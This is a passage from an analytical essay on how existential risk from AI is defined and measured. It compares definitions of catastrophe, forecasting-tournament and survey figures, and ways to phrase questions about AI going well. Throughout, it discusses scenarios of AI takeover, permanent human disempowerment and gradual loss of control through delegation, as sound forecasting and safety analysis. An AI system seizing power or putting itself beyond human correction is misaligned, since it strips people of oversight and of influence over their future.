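| Permanent disempowerment: humans survive but lose for good any real influence over the future | 8% | 12% |
| Humans stay in control of a future far worse than was possible | 10% | 22% |

This forecaster could truthfully put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 3%, 4%, 12% or 22%, depending on the definition. The 3% covers extinction alone, and the 4% adds the permanent end of civilisation. The 12% uses the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints and counts any of them. The 22% uses Bostrom's or Ord's definition, if "far worse" is bad enough to count as destroying humanity's potential. The highest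 answer is more than seven times the lowest, although the forecaster's beliefs about the future are the same in each case.

The rows can be added only because each future belongs to exactly one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that their endpoints can overlap, since an extinct species has also lost its influence, so the answers to separate questions about each endpoint can't simply be added up. A rule such as "use the first row that applies on 1 January 2100" fixes this. The date matters because the regime that ends with the supervolcano would be in the fourth row for thousands of years and then move to the first.

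That regime also shows that the line between the last two rows is not entirely clear. Under a human dictator, humans still control the future, but almost everyone has lost any influence over it. I have put human dictatorships in the fourth row, but a forecaster who put them in the third could give a much higher probability of disempowerment even if we agreed about what will happen.

The expected-value definition also needs a threshold for "a large fraction". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, suggests that a loss of either 50% or 90% of expected value would be a reasonable threshold. Suppose futures in the fourth row keep 30% of the value humanity could otherwise have expected, and futures in the other rows keep almost none. The fourth row then counts at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold, so raising the threshold from 50%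 to 90% lowers the forecaster's answer from 22% to 12%.

### Comparing the future with one that never happened

A resolver can count survivors, but to judge whether humanity has lost its potential, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In a footnote quoted in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Ord mentions two possible ways to make this comparison and deliberately leaves the choice between them to future work.

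We could measure humanity's potential by the best future still open to us. But very good futures remain open under a dictatorship, because the dictator could choose them. Carlsmith compares this to his own freedom to jump out of a window, an option he has but won't take. Greaves imagines a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the dictatorship, so by this measure humanity has lost no potential.

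Ord's other possibility is the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that this assumption excludes the cases people worry about. A permanent dictatorship, for example, is a catastrophe largely because the people in charge won't follow anything like the best policy.

Greaves concludes that the most sensible meaning of "potential" is expected value, which makes the two kinds of definition equivalent in theory. But whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe then depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand. This can have perverse results, because a bad outcome destroys less expected value if the forecaster already thought it likely. Suppose the future will be either good, worth 100, or a dystopia, worth 20, on a scale where extinction is worth 0. An optimist thinks the dystopia is 10% likely, so the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1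 × 20 = 92. The dystopia would destroy 72 of that, or 78%. A pessimist thinks the dystopia is 95% likely, so the expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24, and the dystopia would destroy only 4 of that, or 17%.

With a 50% threshold, the optimist should give a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, and the pessimist should give 0%. This follows from Greaves's general point that an event can't reduce expected value by much if it was almost certain anyway. A question writer can avoid the problem by describing one benchmark future for everybody to use, though people will argue about the choice. For example, the question could ask whether the future will be at least half as good as a world in which today's democracies survive and nobody is poor.

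### When bad news counts as a catastrophe

Carlsmith also noticed that if an existential catastrophe is a large enough drop in expected value, and expected value depends on what people believe, then bad news can count as a catastrophe. His example is learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought. If most of the value we expected was in distant galaxies that turn out not to exist, expected value drops sharply even though nothing has happened to us.

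Greaves describes a similar case that is closer to the scenarios people worry about. A dictatorship takes over the world, and the public reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Only the dictators know that their AI technology makes this impossible. The public finds out years later. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only showed how bad it was.

Whether the discovery counts as a catastrophe depends on how we calculate the change in expected value. Suppose the public thinks there is a 90% chance of overthrowing the regime. If a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, the expected value is 90. The usual method, conditioning, keeps only the possible worlds in which the discovery happens. The dictatorship is permanent in nearly all of them, so the expected value falls to almost 0 and the discovery counts as a catastrophe.

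The alternative, counterfactual imaging, considers what would change in each possible world if the discovery happened there. Finding evidence that a dictatorship is permanent doesn't make it permanent. In worlds where the regime was going to fall, it still falls, but people have been misled, and the expected value stays at 90. The same method should work for Carlsmith's smaller universe, because learning the universe's size doesn't change it.

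A question writer can get most of this benefit by asking what an event causes rather than what it reveals. The resolver also needs to use expectations from before the event. Greaves points out that if everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship since 2010, expectations in 2023 already include it, so judging the dictatorship by those expectations would show no loss.

The remaining problem is whose expectations to use. Carlsmith observes that if they are the forecaster's own, "a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe" starts to mean something like a 50% chance that the forecaster's credence will be above 90%. He suggests using a fixed standard, such as what somebody would believe after thinking about it for six months. That is better, but a resolver would still be judging a belief that perhaps nobody holds.

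### Permanence and value

Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent. Someone who reports on a takeover a year later can see who is in power, but not whether they will still be in power in a thousand years. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a certain date establishes that a collapse is irreversible. They argue that a claim of permanence needs evidence about why recovery would remain impossible.

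Even that evidence can only make permanence likely. A question that has to resolve this century therefore needs a proxy, such as "the regime has lasted for 30 years, and a panel puts the chance of its losing power within the next 200 years at under 5%". This proxy will sometimes be wrong. A regime could meet the condition and then fall after 31 years, or one that will last forever might take power too late to meet it before the deadline.

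Removing the permanence requirement causes a different problem. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an enormous number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants. After 2200, life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as in human extinction, so this counts as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition. But nobody thinks it is a realistic danger, and requiring permanence excludes it.

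The resolver also needs a view of what is valuable. If people irreversibly decided to live well on Earth and never become posthuman, this would be a crunch on a literal reading of Bostrom's categories, but many people would be delighted with that future. Somebody who assumes that humanity should settle other galaxies will count far more futures as disasters than somebody who doesn't.

### When successors replace humans

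The definitions disagree even about what has to die out, although extinction seems to need much less interpretation. Bostrom's definitions refer to Earth-originating intelligent life. An AI that killed every human would itself be intelligent and come from Earth, so intelligent life wouldn't be extinct. To count this as an existential catastrophe, we would have to use the second half of these definitions and argue that the AI's future would be much less desirable than ours.

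Greaves offers a narrower version, "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, the deaths of all humans count only if the AI that replaces them can't feel anything. Ord's "humanity" includes any new moral agents that we give rise to. *Are existential risks just about humanity* considers a broader definition, the loss of the potential for value anywhere in the universe, but concludes that it wouldn't quite work. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, focuses on humanity, partly because most public discussion does.

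Ordinary evolution shows why it makes sense to allow for successors. If our descendants changed so much over a million years that biologists classified them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct and nobody would have been harmed. Genetic engineering or uploading minds to computers could produce the same result much faster. Greaves argues that replacement by AI needn't be a catastrophe either, if the AI has the properties that make humans matter. Even an AI that can't feel might create large numbers of beings with good lives.

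For many people, it also matters whether humans chose to be replaced. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may eventually be the right thing to do, but he wants people to choose it "on purpose, with full knowledge" of what they are doing. He worries about AI systems forcing it on us. If AI systems took over and then built a wonderful civilisation, the takeover would therefore be a disaster because humans didn't choose it, but not if judged only by the civilisation that followed.

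Choice doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* includes the possibility that people deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. If a question excluded replacements that humans chose, this case wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe. "Humans chose" is also vague, because the decision might come from a referendum, a parliament or the board of one company.

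These disagreements can change the answer even when people agree about what will happen. If the forecaster in the table came to think that the AI systems in the third row would run the future well, that row's 8% would no longer count as a loss of value, and the total would fall from 22% to 14%. Carlsmith sensibly gives separate probabilities to the claims that AI will permanently disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Readers who are more optimistic about AI values can replace only the second number.

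### When the loss is gradual

Most definitions refer to an event, and Ord says he means "a single decisive event" rather than several whose combined effect is bad. Kasirzadeh calls the usual view of AI risk the decisive hypothesis, in which the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-related harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, gradually weaken the institutions society depends on. A moderate shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes a permanent collapse.

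The final shock that triggers a collapse might have nothing to do with AI. If a drought brings down governments that AI-generated propaganda has already weakened, a question about whether "AI causes" the collapse could resolve either way. The question writer has to decide in advance whether AI must be the main cause or just one necessary cause.

Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends with a visible collapse, but people could also lose influence without one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing one decision after another to machines because the machines make better decisions. Each step could be reasonable, but humans might eventually have no practical way to change what the machines do, even if they were healthy, prosperous and still formally in charge. People delegate all the time and take the work back when they are unhappy with it, so delegation should count as an existential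 catastrophe only if they could no longer do that.

The expected-value definition can miss a large loss that happens gradually. Suppose society takes 100 steps, each of which destroys 2% of the remaining expected value. Together, the steps destroy about 87% of the original expected value, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Yet no existential catastrophe has occurred under this definition, because no single step destroyed more than 2%.

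Another definition Greaves considers avoids this by comparing two dates instead of looking for an event. Under this definition, a catastrophe occurs between the dates if expected value, calculated from objective chances instead of anyone's beliefs, is much lower at the second date than at the first. Question writers can similarly ask about a state of affairs, such as whether, in 2100, humans can still shut down or replace the AI systems that run their governments. They then don't have to specify when control was lost or which step caused the loss.

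People can also easily miss gradual loss when they estimate the risk in stages. Many would first estimate the chance of a global AI disaster and then the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this leaves out permanent losses that happen without a disaster. If 5 of the 8 percentage points for disempowerment in the table come from gradual delegation, this method gives a total of 7% for the first three rows instead of 12%.

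### Asking only about extinction

Asking only about extinction avoids most of these arguments. A clairvoyant could say whether any members of *Homo sapiens* were alive on a given date without judging whether their lives were worthwhile. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what someone means, because everybody understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. Some researchers limit their work in this way. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives Bostrom's broad definition and then limits the review to extinction.

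The question's writer still needs to specify whether uploaded minds and genetically altered descendants count as human. They should also either set a minimum population or specify that the question resolves "no" if a few humans survive, even if they can't have children. Sienicki and Sienicki note that losing the ability to reproduce isn't yet extinction. These are small problems compared with defining "potential".

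A narrow question also makes it harder to exaggerate the risk. People live in many places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure, so a forecaster who gives a high probability of extinction has to explain how AI would kill all of them, not just how it could destroy the world economy.

Most people also agree that extinction would be terrible, whatever they think about posthumans, though Greaves lists some philosophical exceptions. If the value of the future is the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, extinction is an enormous loss. This is less clear if an outcome can only be bad for people who exist whether or not it happens, because people who are never born don't lose anything. Some people give so much weight to preventing suffering, or to the harm humans do to other animals, that they might not think extinction is bad at all. People who disagree about how bad extinction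 would be can still agree on whether it has happened.

The main objection is that extinction is only part of what people worry about. In the table, it accounts for 3 of the 22 percentage points. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also count permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential risks from AI. Leaving out the third and fourth rows could matter a great deal, but leaving out the second may not matter much, because Grey and Segerie consider an irrecoverable collapse extremely unlikely.

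An extinction forecast can even fall while the overall risk rises. Suppose a safety policy makes AI systems less likely to kill people but more likely to end up in charge of them, so that the chance of extinction falls from 3% to 2% and the chance of disempowerment rises from 8% to 12%. Someone who tracked only extinction would conclude that the policy had cut the risk by a third, although the combined chance of the four outcomes had risen from 22% to 25%.

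Forecasters also have the least incentive to be accurate about extinction, because of the scoring problem described in the first section. Bostrom made the same point about bets. Survivors could, however, in principle settle a question about disempowerment, if whoever was in charge allowed it.

It is probably best to ask about extinction and disempowerment separately and publish both probabilities. Disempowerment is harder to define, but a question can describe it by who can change which decisions, without asking whether the result is good. Carlsmith thinks his overall probability of permanent disempowerment has a clearer meaning than some of the steps in his argument. Greaves observes that anyone who replaces a value judgement with a description relies on their own beliefs about which cases matter, so the question writer should say what the description is meant to capture.

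The fourth outcome, in which humans keep control but waste most of what they could have had, should have its own question. Of the four, it depends most on the forecaster's values, and combining it with the others would make the total almost impossible to interpret. Anyone who does publish a single figure for "existential catastrophe" should at least list which of the four outcomes it includes.

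## Reading published estimates of existential risk from AI

People often give their estimate of existential risk from AI as a single number, which they call "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The number alone doesn't identify which of the four outcomes in the previous section they mean. To work out what a published estimate measures, a reader needs to know:

- which outcome counts, such as extinction, mass death or permanent disempowerment
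- what counts as AI causing it, and whether that includes people misusing AI
- the time window
- any condition, such as assuming that somebody builds AGI
- who answered, how the researchers chose them, and whether the figure is a mean or a median
- the answer format, such as a percentage or "1 in X"

### Extinction and catastrophe in a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. They made forecasts alone, revised them in teams, and could win prizes for well-argued reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that "extinction" meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered these questions.

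| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A writer who wants the experts' figure for AI risk this century can therefore choose between 3% and 12%. The 12% is for a disaster that would kill at least 800 million people at today's population. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, because even the Black Death took decades to kill about a fifth of the world's population. Humanity could still recover from such a disaster, so it isn't necessarily existential.

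The tournament also left out permanent disempowerment, which needn't kill anyone. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes both that and extinction, so the experts' probability of one should be at least about 3% and could easily be above 12%.

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people without the assumption. For AI experts it was 6% instead of 2%. Some of this difference may come from counting other causes of extinction, because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" and didn't say that AI had to cause it. Superforecasters in the main tournament had also given 1% for extinction from all causes, without assuming AGI.

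Hadshar also compares the tournament's forecasts with older estimates. The row for AI killing more than 10% of humans includes a figure of about 14% from Carlsmith. Hadshar explains in a footnote that this is the chance, by 2070, of AI systems seeking power in ways that do something like $1 trillion of damage. That could happen without any deaths, so anyone who copies the row without its footnote will be comparing two different events.

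### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The tournament's experts and superforecasters did little to persuade each other, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. (A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), came out much later, so its date is no guide to the age of the forecasts.)

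The 11 "sceptics" had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the researchers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the gap between their estimates doesn't show how far superforecasters and experts disagree in general.

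The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

The team had wanted to keep its definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. After interviewing experts, however, it couldn't write satisfying criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia, and had even more trouble with the destruction of humanity's potential. Its concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The final definition required at least one of three things:

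- Humanity goes extinct.
- World economic output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

This would pass the clairvoyance test, but no human resolver could confirm a collapse that has to last a million years.

Details of the definition changed some forecasts. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3% after realising that a disaster before 2100 would count even if the last survivors died in 2120 or 2220. The same person then worked out that a $1 trillion economy implied the deaths of about 85% of the population, and lowered the forecast to 0.2%.

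One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential risk from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately go extinct. By Ord's definition, this mostly moves probability from one kind of existential catastrophe to another, but it appears in the study as a fall in existential risk.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. The groups' final forecasts didn't overlap. The sceptics' ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%.

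Many sceptics thought AI would struggle to kill people in remote places, so the two groups might have disagreed mainly about whether it could kill the last few survivors. To check this, the researchers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. The ratio between the medians fell from 167 to 32, but the difference grew from 20 to 31 percentage points, so the difficulty of killing everyone can't be the main thing they disagreed about.

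The question about 60% of humans also defined "AI causes" broadly, so that a disaster counted if it wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. One sceptic took this to include criminals designing a virus with AI, and a nuclear war that broke out because AI had changed the balance of power. The sceptic thought that by 2100 almost any disaster other than an asteroid strike would probably involve AI. Someone who considered only machines seizing power would be answering a much narrower question.

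### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, whose definition of top-expert AI appeared earlier, commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project that he found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than "extremely bad outcomes due to AI", though his probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's.

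Suppose someone gives extremely bad outcomes from AI a 20% chance and extinction a 4% chance, and thinks the collapse scenarios are very unlikely. They would answer about 4% under the study's definition. They would look much less worried than the median concerned participant, even if both gave extremely bad outcomes the same probability.

Greenblatt also criticised a question about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. It was unclear whether humans would count as displaced if they followed the advice of AIs that served them well, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard displacement as bad.

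He suggested asking instead whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. To exclude a handover that people wanted and that went well, the question would also require that nobody had intended these AIs as successors, or that whoever appointed them would regret it. The team welcomed this as a starting point for future questions about AI takeover. They also pointed out that their own definition had captured a lot of the risk that the concerned participants saw, which is fair, since those participants' median estimate was 20%.

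### Why the groups agreed more about the next thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer in a separate survey about a wider set of harms caused by AI or people using it. These included extinction, a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level, and very low well-being, defined as the median country scoring below 4 out of 10 when people rated their own lives. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

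| Outcome and window | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Wider harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Wider harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The top and bottom rows come from the report's abstract. They differ in both the outcome and the time window, so the convergence can't be attributed to either change alone. The middle row, from an appendix, helps to separate the two changes. Widening the outcome accounts for most of the fall in the ratio but increases the gap in percentage points, and only the longer window reduces that gap. The gap in points usually matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm is proportional to probability.

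People who give similar total estimates can also be worried about different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. But sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. Sceptics also expected most of the danger to come after 2100. Their medians were 12% for 2100 to 2200 and 20% for the following eight centuries, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned group.

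The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, not the 30% in the table. Rosenberg and colleagues got the 30% by subtracting the median answer for "none of these harms in 1,000 years" (70%) from 100%. Medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent. Adding the medians would put the groups less than one point apart, while subtracting puts them ten points apart.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* shows how easily these figures get mixed up. It lists the tournament's 3% and 0.38% for extinction by 2100, then says that "even AI risk sceptics" saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes over 1,000 years. The 0.38% comes from 88 superforecasters, and the 30% comes from the 11 sceptics, who were asked about a different outcome over a much longer period. A reader would probably assume that the same superforecasters gave both figures.

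### The AI Impacts survey's extinction questions

The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues had three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw at most one of them.

| What causes it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
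| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers appear in the survey report under a heading about human extinction, but a respondent who expected AI to take over and keep everyone alive could have answered 90%. The results therefore don't give a separate figure for extinction and can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%.

People gave a higher probability to disaster from losing control of AI than to disaster from AI advances in general, although losing control is only one way those advances could be disastrous. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a specific danger made it easier to imagine. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to give round numbers. Across the three questions, between 41% and 51%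 of respondents answered 10% or more, so a fairly small shift moved the median from 5% to 10%.

Adding a 100-year limit to the question hardly lowered respondents' estimates. Either they expected most of the risk to fall within those 100 years, or they paid little attention to the limit.

Grace and colleagues also asked people to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%. This was well below 16.2%, even though the category should be at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and assuming HLMI should increase the risk. The answer format may explain the difference, because having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered people's answers.

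### Lost value, takeover and mass death

In his 2021 survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, and his questions didn't mention deaths. The 44 respondents gave, on average, roughly a 30% chance of this loss of value resulting from too little technical safety research, and roughly a 40% chance of it resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

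These numbers are much higher than the AI Impacts medians, but comparing them means little. Bensinger's survey would count a future in which everyone is comfortable but humanity achieves a tenth of what it could have. Its respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk, many presumably because they thought it was high.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided some of this confusion in *My views on "doom"* (2023) by giving separate figures:

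- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of that arrival

Christiano's figures overlap. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. Adding the 20% to the 22% for a takeover would count those 11 points twice, so the chance of a takeover or mass death is 22% + 9% = 31%. The other 15 points of the 46% cover further ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia. His p(doom) could reasonably be reported as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether "doom" means mass death, a takeover or any ruined future.

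### Percentages and odds

In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the answer format affected estimates far more than any definition discussed so far. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people who gave a percentage had a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. The median was 1 in 15 million among people who filled in "1 in X" odds and saw examples of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

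Accounts of this result disagree about which outcome respondents were estimating. The forum post describes extinction from any cause, whereas Grace and colleagues describe a gap of "nearly six orders of magnitude" (almost a millionfold) in estimates of existential risk from AI. They add that the respondents were college graduates. It is safest to cite the result as evidence about how people estimate small probabilities, not as the public's view of AI.

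The experiment also changed both the answer scale and the use of examples. A percentage scale may lead people to treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, while examples of very rare events encourage tiny answers. Neither format is obviously right. The tournament's superforecasters gave 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, for extinction by 2100 from causes other than human activity alone. Even with that exclusion, their estimate is more than 600 times the public's 1 in 15 million, but their 1% for all causes is well below the public's 5%.

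Experienced forecasters can have trouble with small numbers too. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration described "endlessly arguing with myself" about how many zeroes to put after the decimal point. Another corrected an earlier answer, saying they had typed one in ten million instead of one in a million. But the report lists that earlier answer as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion. Writing one in ten million as a decimal, 0.0000001, and then adding a percent sign would produce this discrepancy.

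A published percentage may not be a probability. In 2025, LEAP's report said the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. Someone who expects that share to be 30% should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. After critics on the forum pointed this out, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

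### Why nobody can be paid for predicting extinction

As the first section explained, forecasters get the best expected score by giving extinction a probability of zero, because nobody would be left to reward those who predicted it. There would be survivors of a catastrophe as the tournament defines it, but participants would still have to wait until 2100 for their scores.

Even a forecaster who could wait would gain little from accuracy. If someone believes an event has probability p but states q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², and only the last term depends on q. An expert who believes 3% but says 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, worsens their expected score by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. The tournament's main disagreement about AI extinction would therefore barely affect anyone's score.

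For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions were closest scored highest. This let the institute calculate scores straight away and gave participants a reason to think about which arguments would persuade others. But someone with strong private reasons to expect a disaster gained nothing from reflecting them in their own forecast.

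Forecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other people's forecasts, gave lower risks. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), compared with 3% among all the AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another. Their scores may therefore show how well they know their colleagues.

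The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so short-term results don't show which group to trust either.

### A forecast from September 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recently gave an estimate with a fairly clear outcome and time window. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, after publicly backing a colleague who had resigned over the risk. He also wrote that AI "could kill all humans". A forecaster turning this into a question would still need to know whether people using AI as a weapon would count, and whether the estimate assumes that companies keep developing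 AI at their current pace. "Over 10%" is also only a lower limit.

Even so, this estimate can be compared with the tournament's. If humanity died out by 2036, the answer to the tournament's question about extinction by 2050 would also be yes, provided that AI was the cause. Hubinger should therefore give that question more than 10%, whereas the median AI expert in 2022 gave it 1.1% and the median superforecaster 0.03%. The tournament allowed more time and counted a population of up to 4,999 as extinct, which should have made its estimates higher. Some of the gap may come from four years of rapid progress in AI, and some from comparing one worried researcher with the median of a group.

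## Turning "AI going well" into questions

The estimates in the previous section cover only futures in which AI causes a disaster. Someone who gives existential catastrophe a 10% chance can't conclude that AI has a 90% chance of going well, because few people would be pleased with every future in the other 90%. Those futures might include one in which AI cures most diseases, one much like today but with better software, and one in which most people have less money and less say in government but could still recover both.

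A question about AI going well therefore needs its own criteria. Its author has to choose who AI should be good for, when to check, whose values to use, and what to compare the result with.

### Good for whom, by when and by whose values

AI could go well for one country and badly for another. If American companies sold AI customer service to the whole world, incomes in the United States could rise while call-centre workers in the Philippines lost their jobs. Asking about humanity as a whole doesn't fully solve this, because average income can rise while billions of people get poorer.

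Including animals or AI systems could change the answer completely. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* announced the philosopher William MacAskill's essay series on the long-term future. One reader replied that most wild animals probably have bad lives and greatly outnumber humans, so the world may already be bad overall. MacAskill answered that digital beings would matter far more. The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he expects the solar system could hold over a billion times as many digital beings as wild animals.

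Another reader pointed out that if these beings had rights, humans would lose power at once because they would be so heavily outnumbered. People who count only humans might call that a disaster, but those who count every being that can feel might call it a success. The economist Tyler Cowen asked the philosopher Peter Singer about a similar case, in which aliens might do away with humans but be happier on Earth than we are. Singer said he would fight on the aliens' side.

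The answer also depends on the date. If AI put many people out of work in the 2030s but made their grandchildren rich, the answer could be no in 2035 and yes in 2080. It could also change from yes to no, for instance if everyone enjoyed cheap AI services for twenty years while a small group gained control of them.

Even people who agree on all this may disagree about how much freedom is worth giving up for comfort. People in 2050 might be happy with a society that we would hate, perhaps because AI systems had influenced what they want. The question's author then has to decide whether to judge that society by the standards of the people living in it or by ours. MacAskill suggests using the views that someone would hold after ideal reflection, but no resolver could look those up.

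### How the comparison changes the answer

Suppose that in 2050 the average income is twice what it was in 2026, after inflation. Most of the gains went to the richest people, so the median income has risen by only 20%. Elections still take place, but three companies run the AI systems that the government, the courts and the army depend on, and no elected government has managed to overrule them.

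The table below is about whether AI has gone well for the median person's income. In this scenario, median income was 100 in 2026 and is 120 in 2050.

| Compared with | Median income in the comparison | Has AI gone well? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | Yes |
| A 2050 without AI, in which every income has grown by 1.5% a year | 143 | No |
| An equally rich 2050 that shares income as people did in 2026 | 200 | No |
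| A 2050 in which AI has wrecked the economy | 50 | Yes |

Every row uses the same people, date and measure, so the answer changes from yes to no only because the comparison changes. An economist would probably compare against the 2050 without AI, because incomes usually grow even without it. The equally rich 2050 is a modest version of "the best achievable future", since it changes only who gets the money. The last comparison might appeal to someone who had expected a disaster.

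The answer also depends on the measure. The average income of 200 is well above the 143 that people would have had without AI. Measured by political power, though, most people in this 2050 are worse off than in 2026, whatever they earn.

One survey shows how easily readers could confuse two of these comparisons. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) reports what global strategists and foresight practitioners expected in late 2024. Of these respondents, 58% expected AI to do more good than harm in world affairs during the following decade, but 62% thought the world would be worse off in ten years than it was then. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have given both of these answers, because the two shares add up to 120%. Those people may consistently think that AI will help but that wars or climate change will do more harm.

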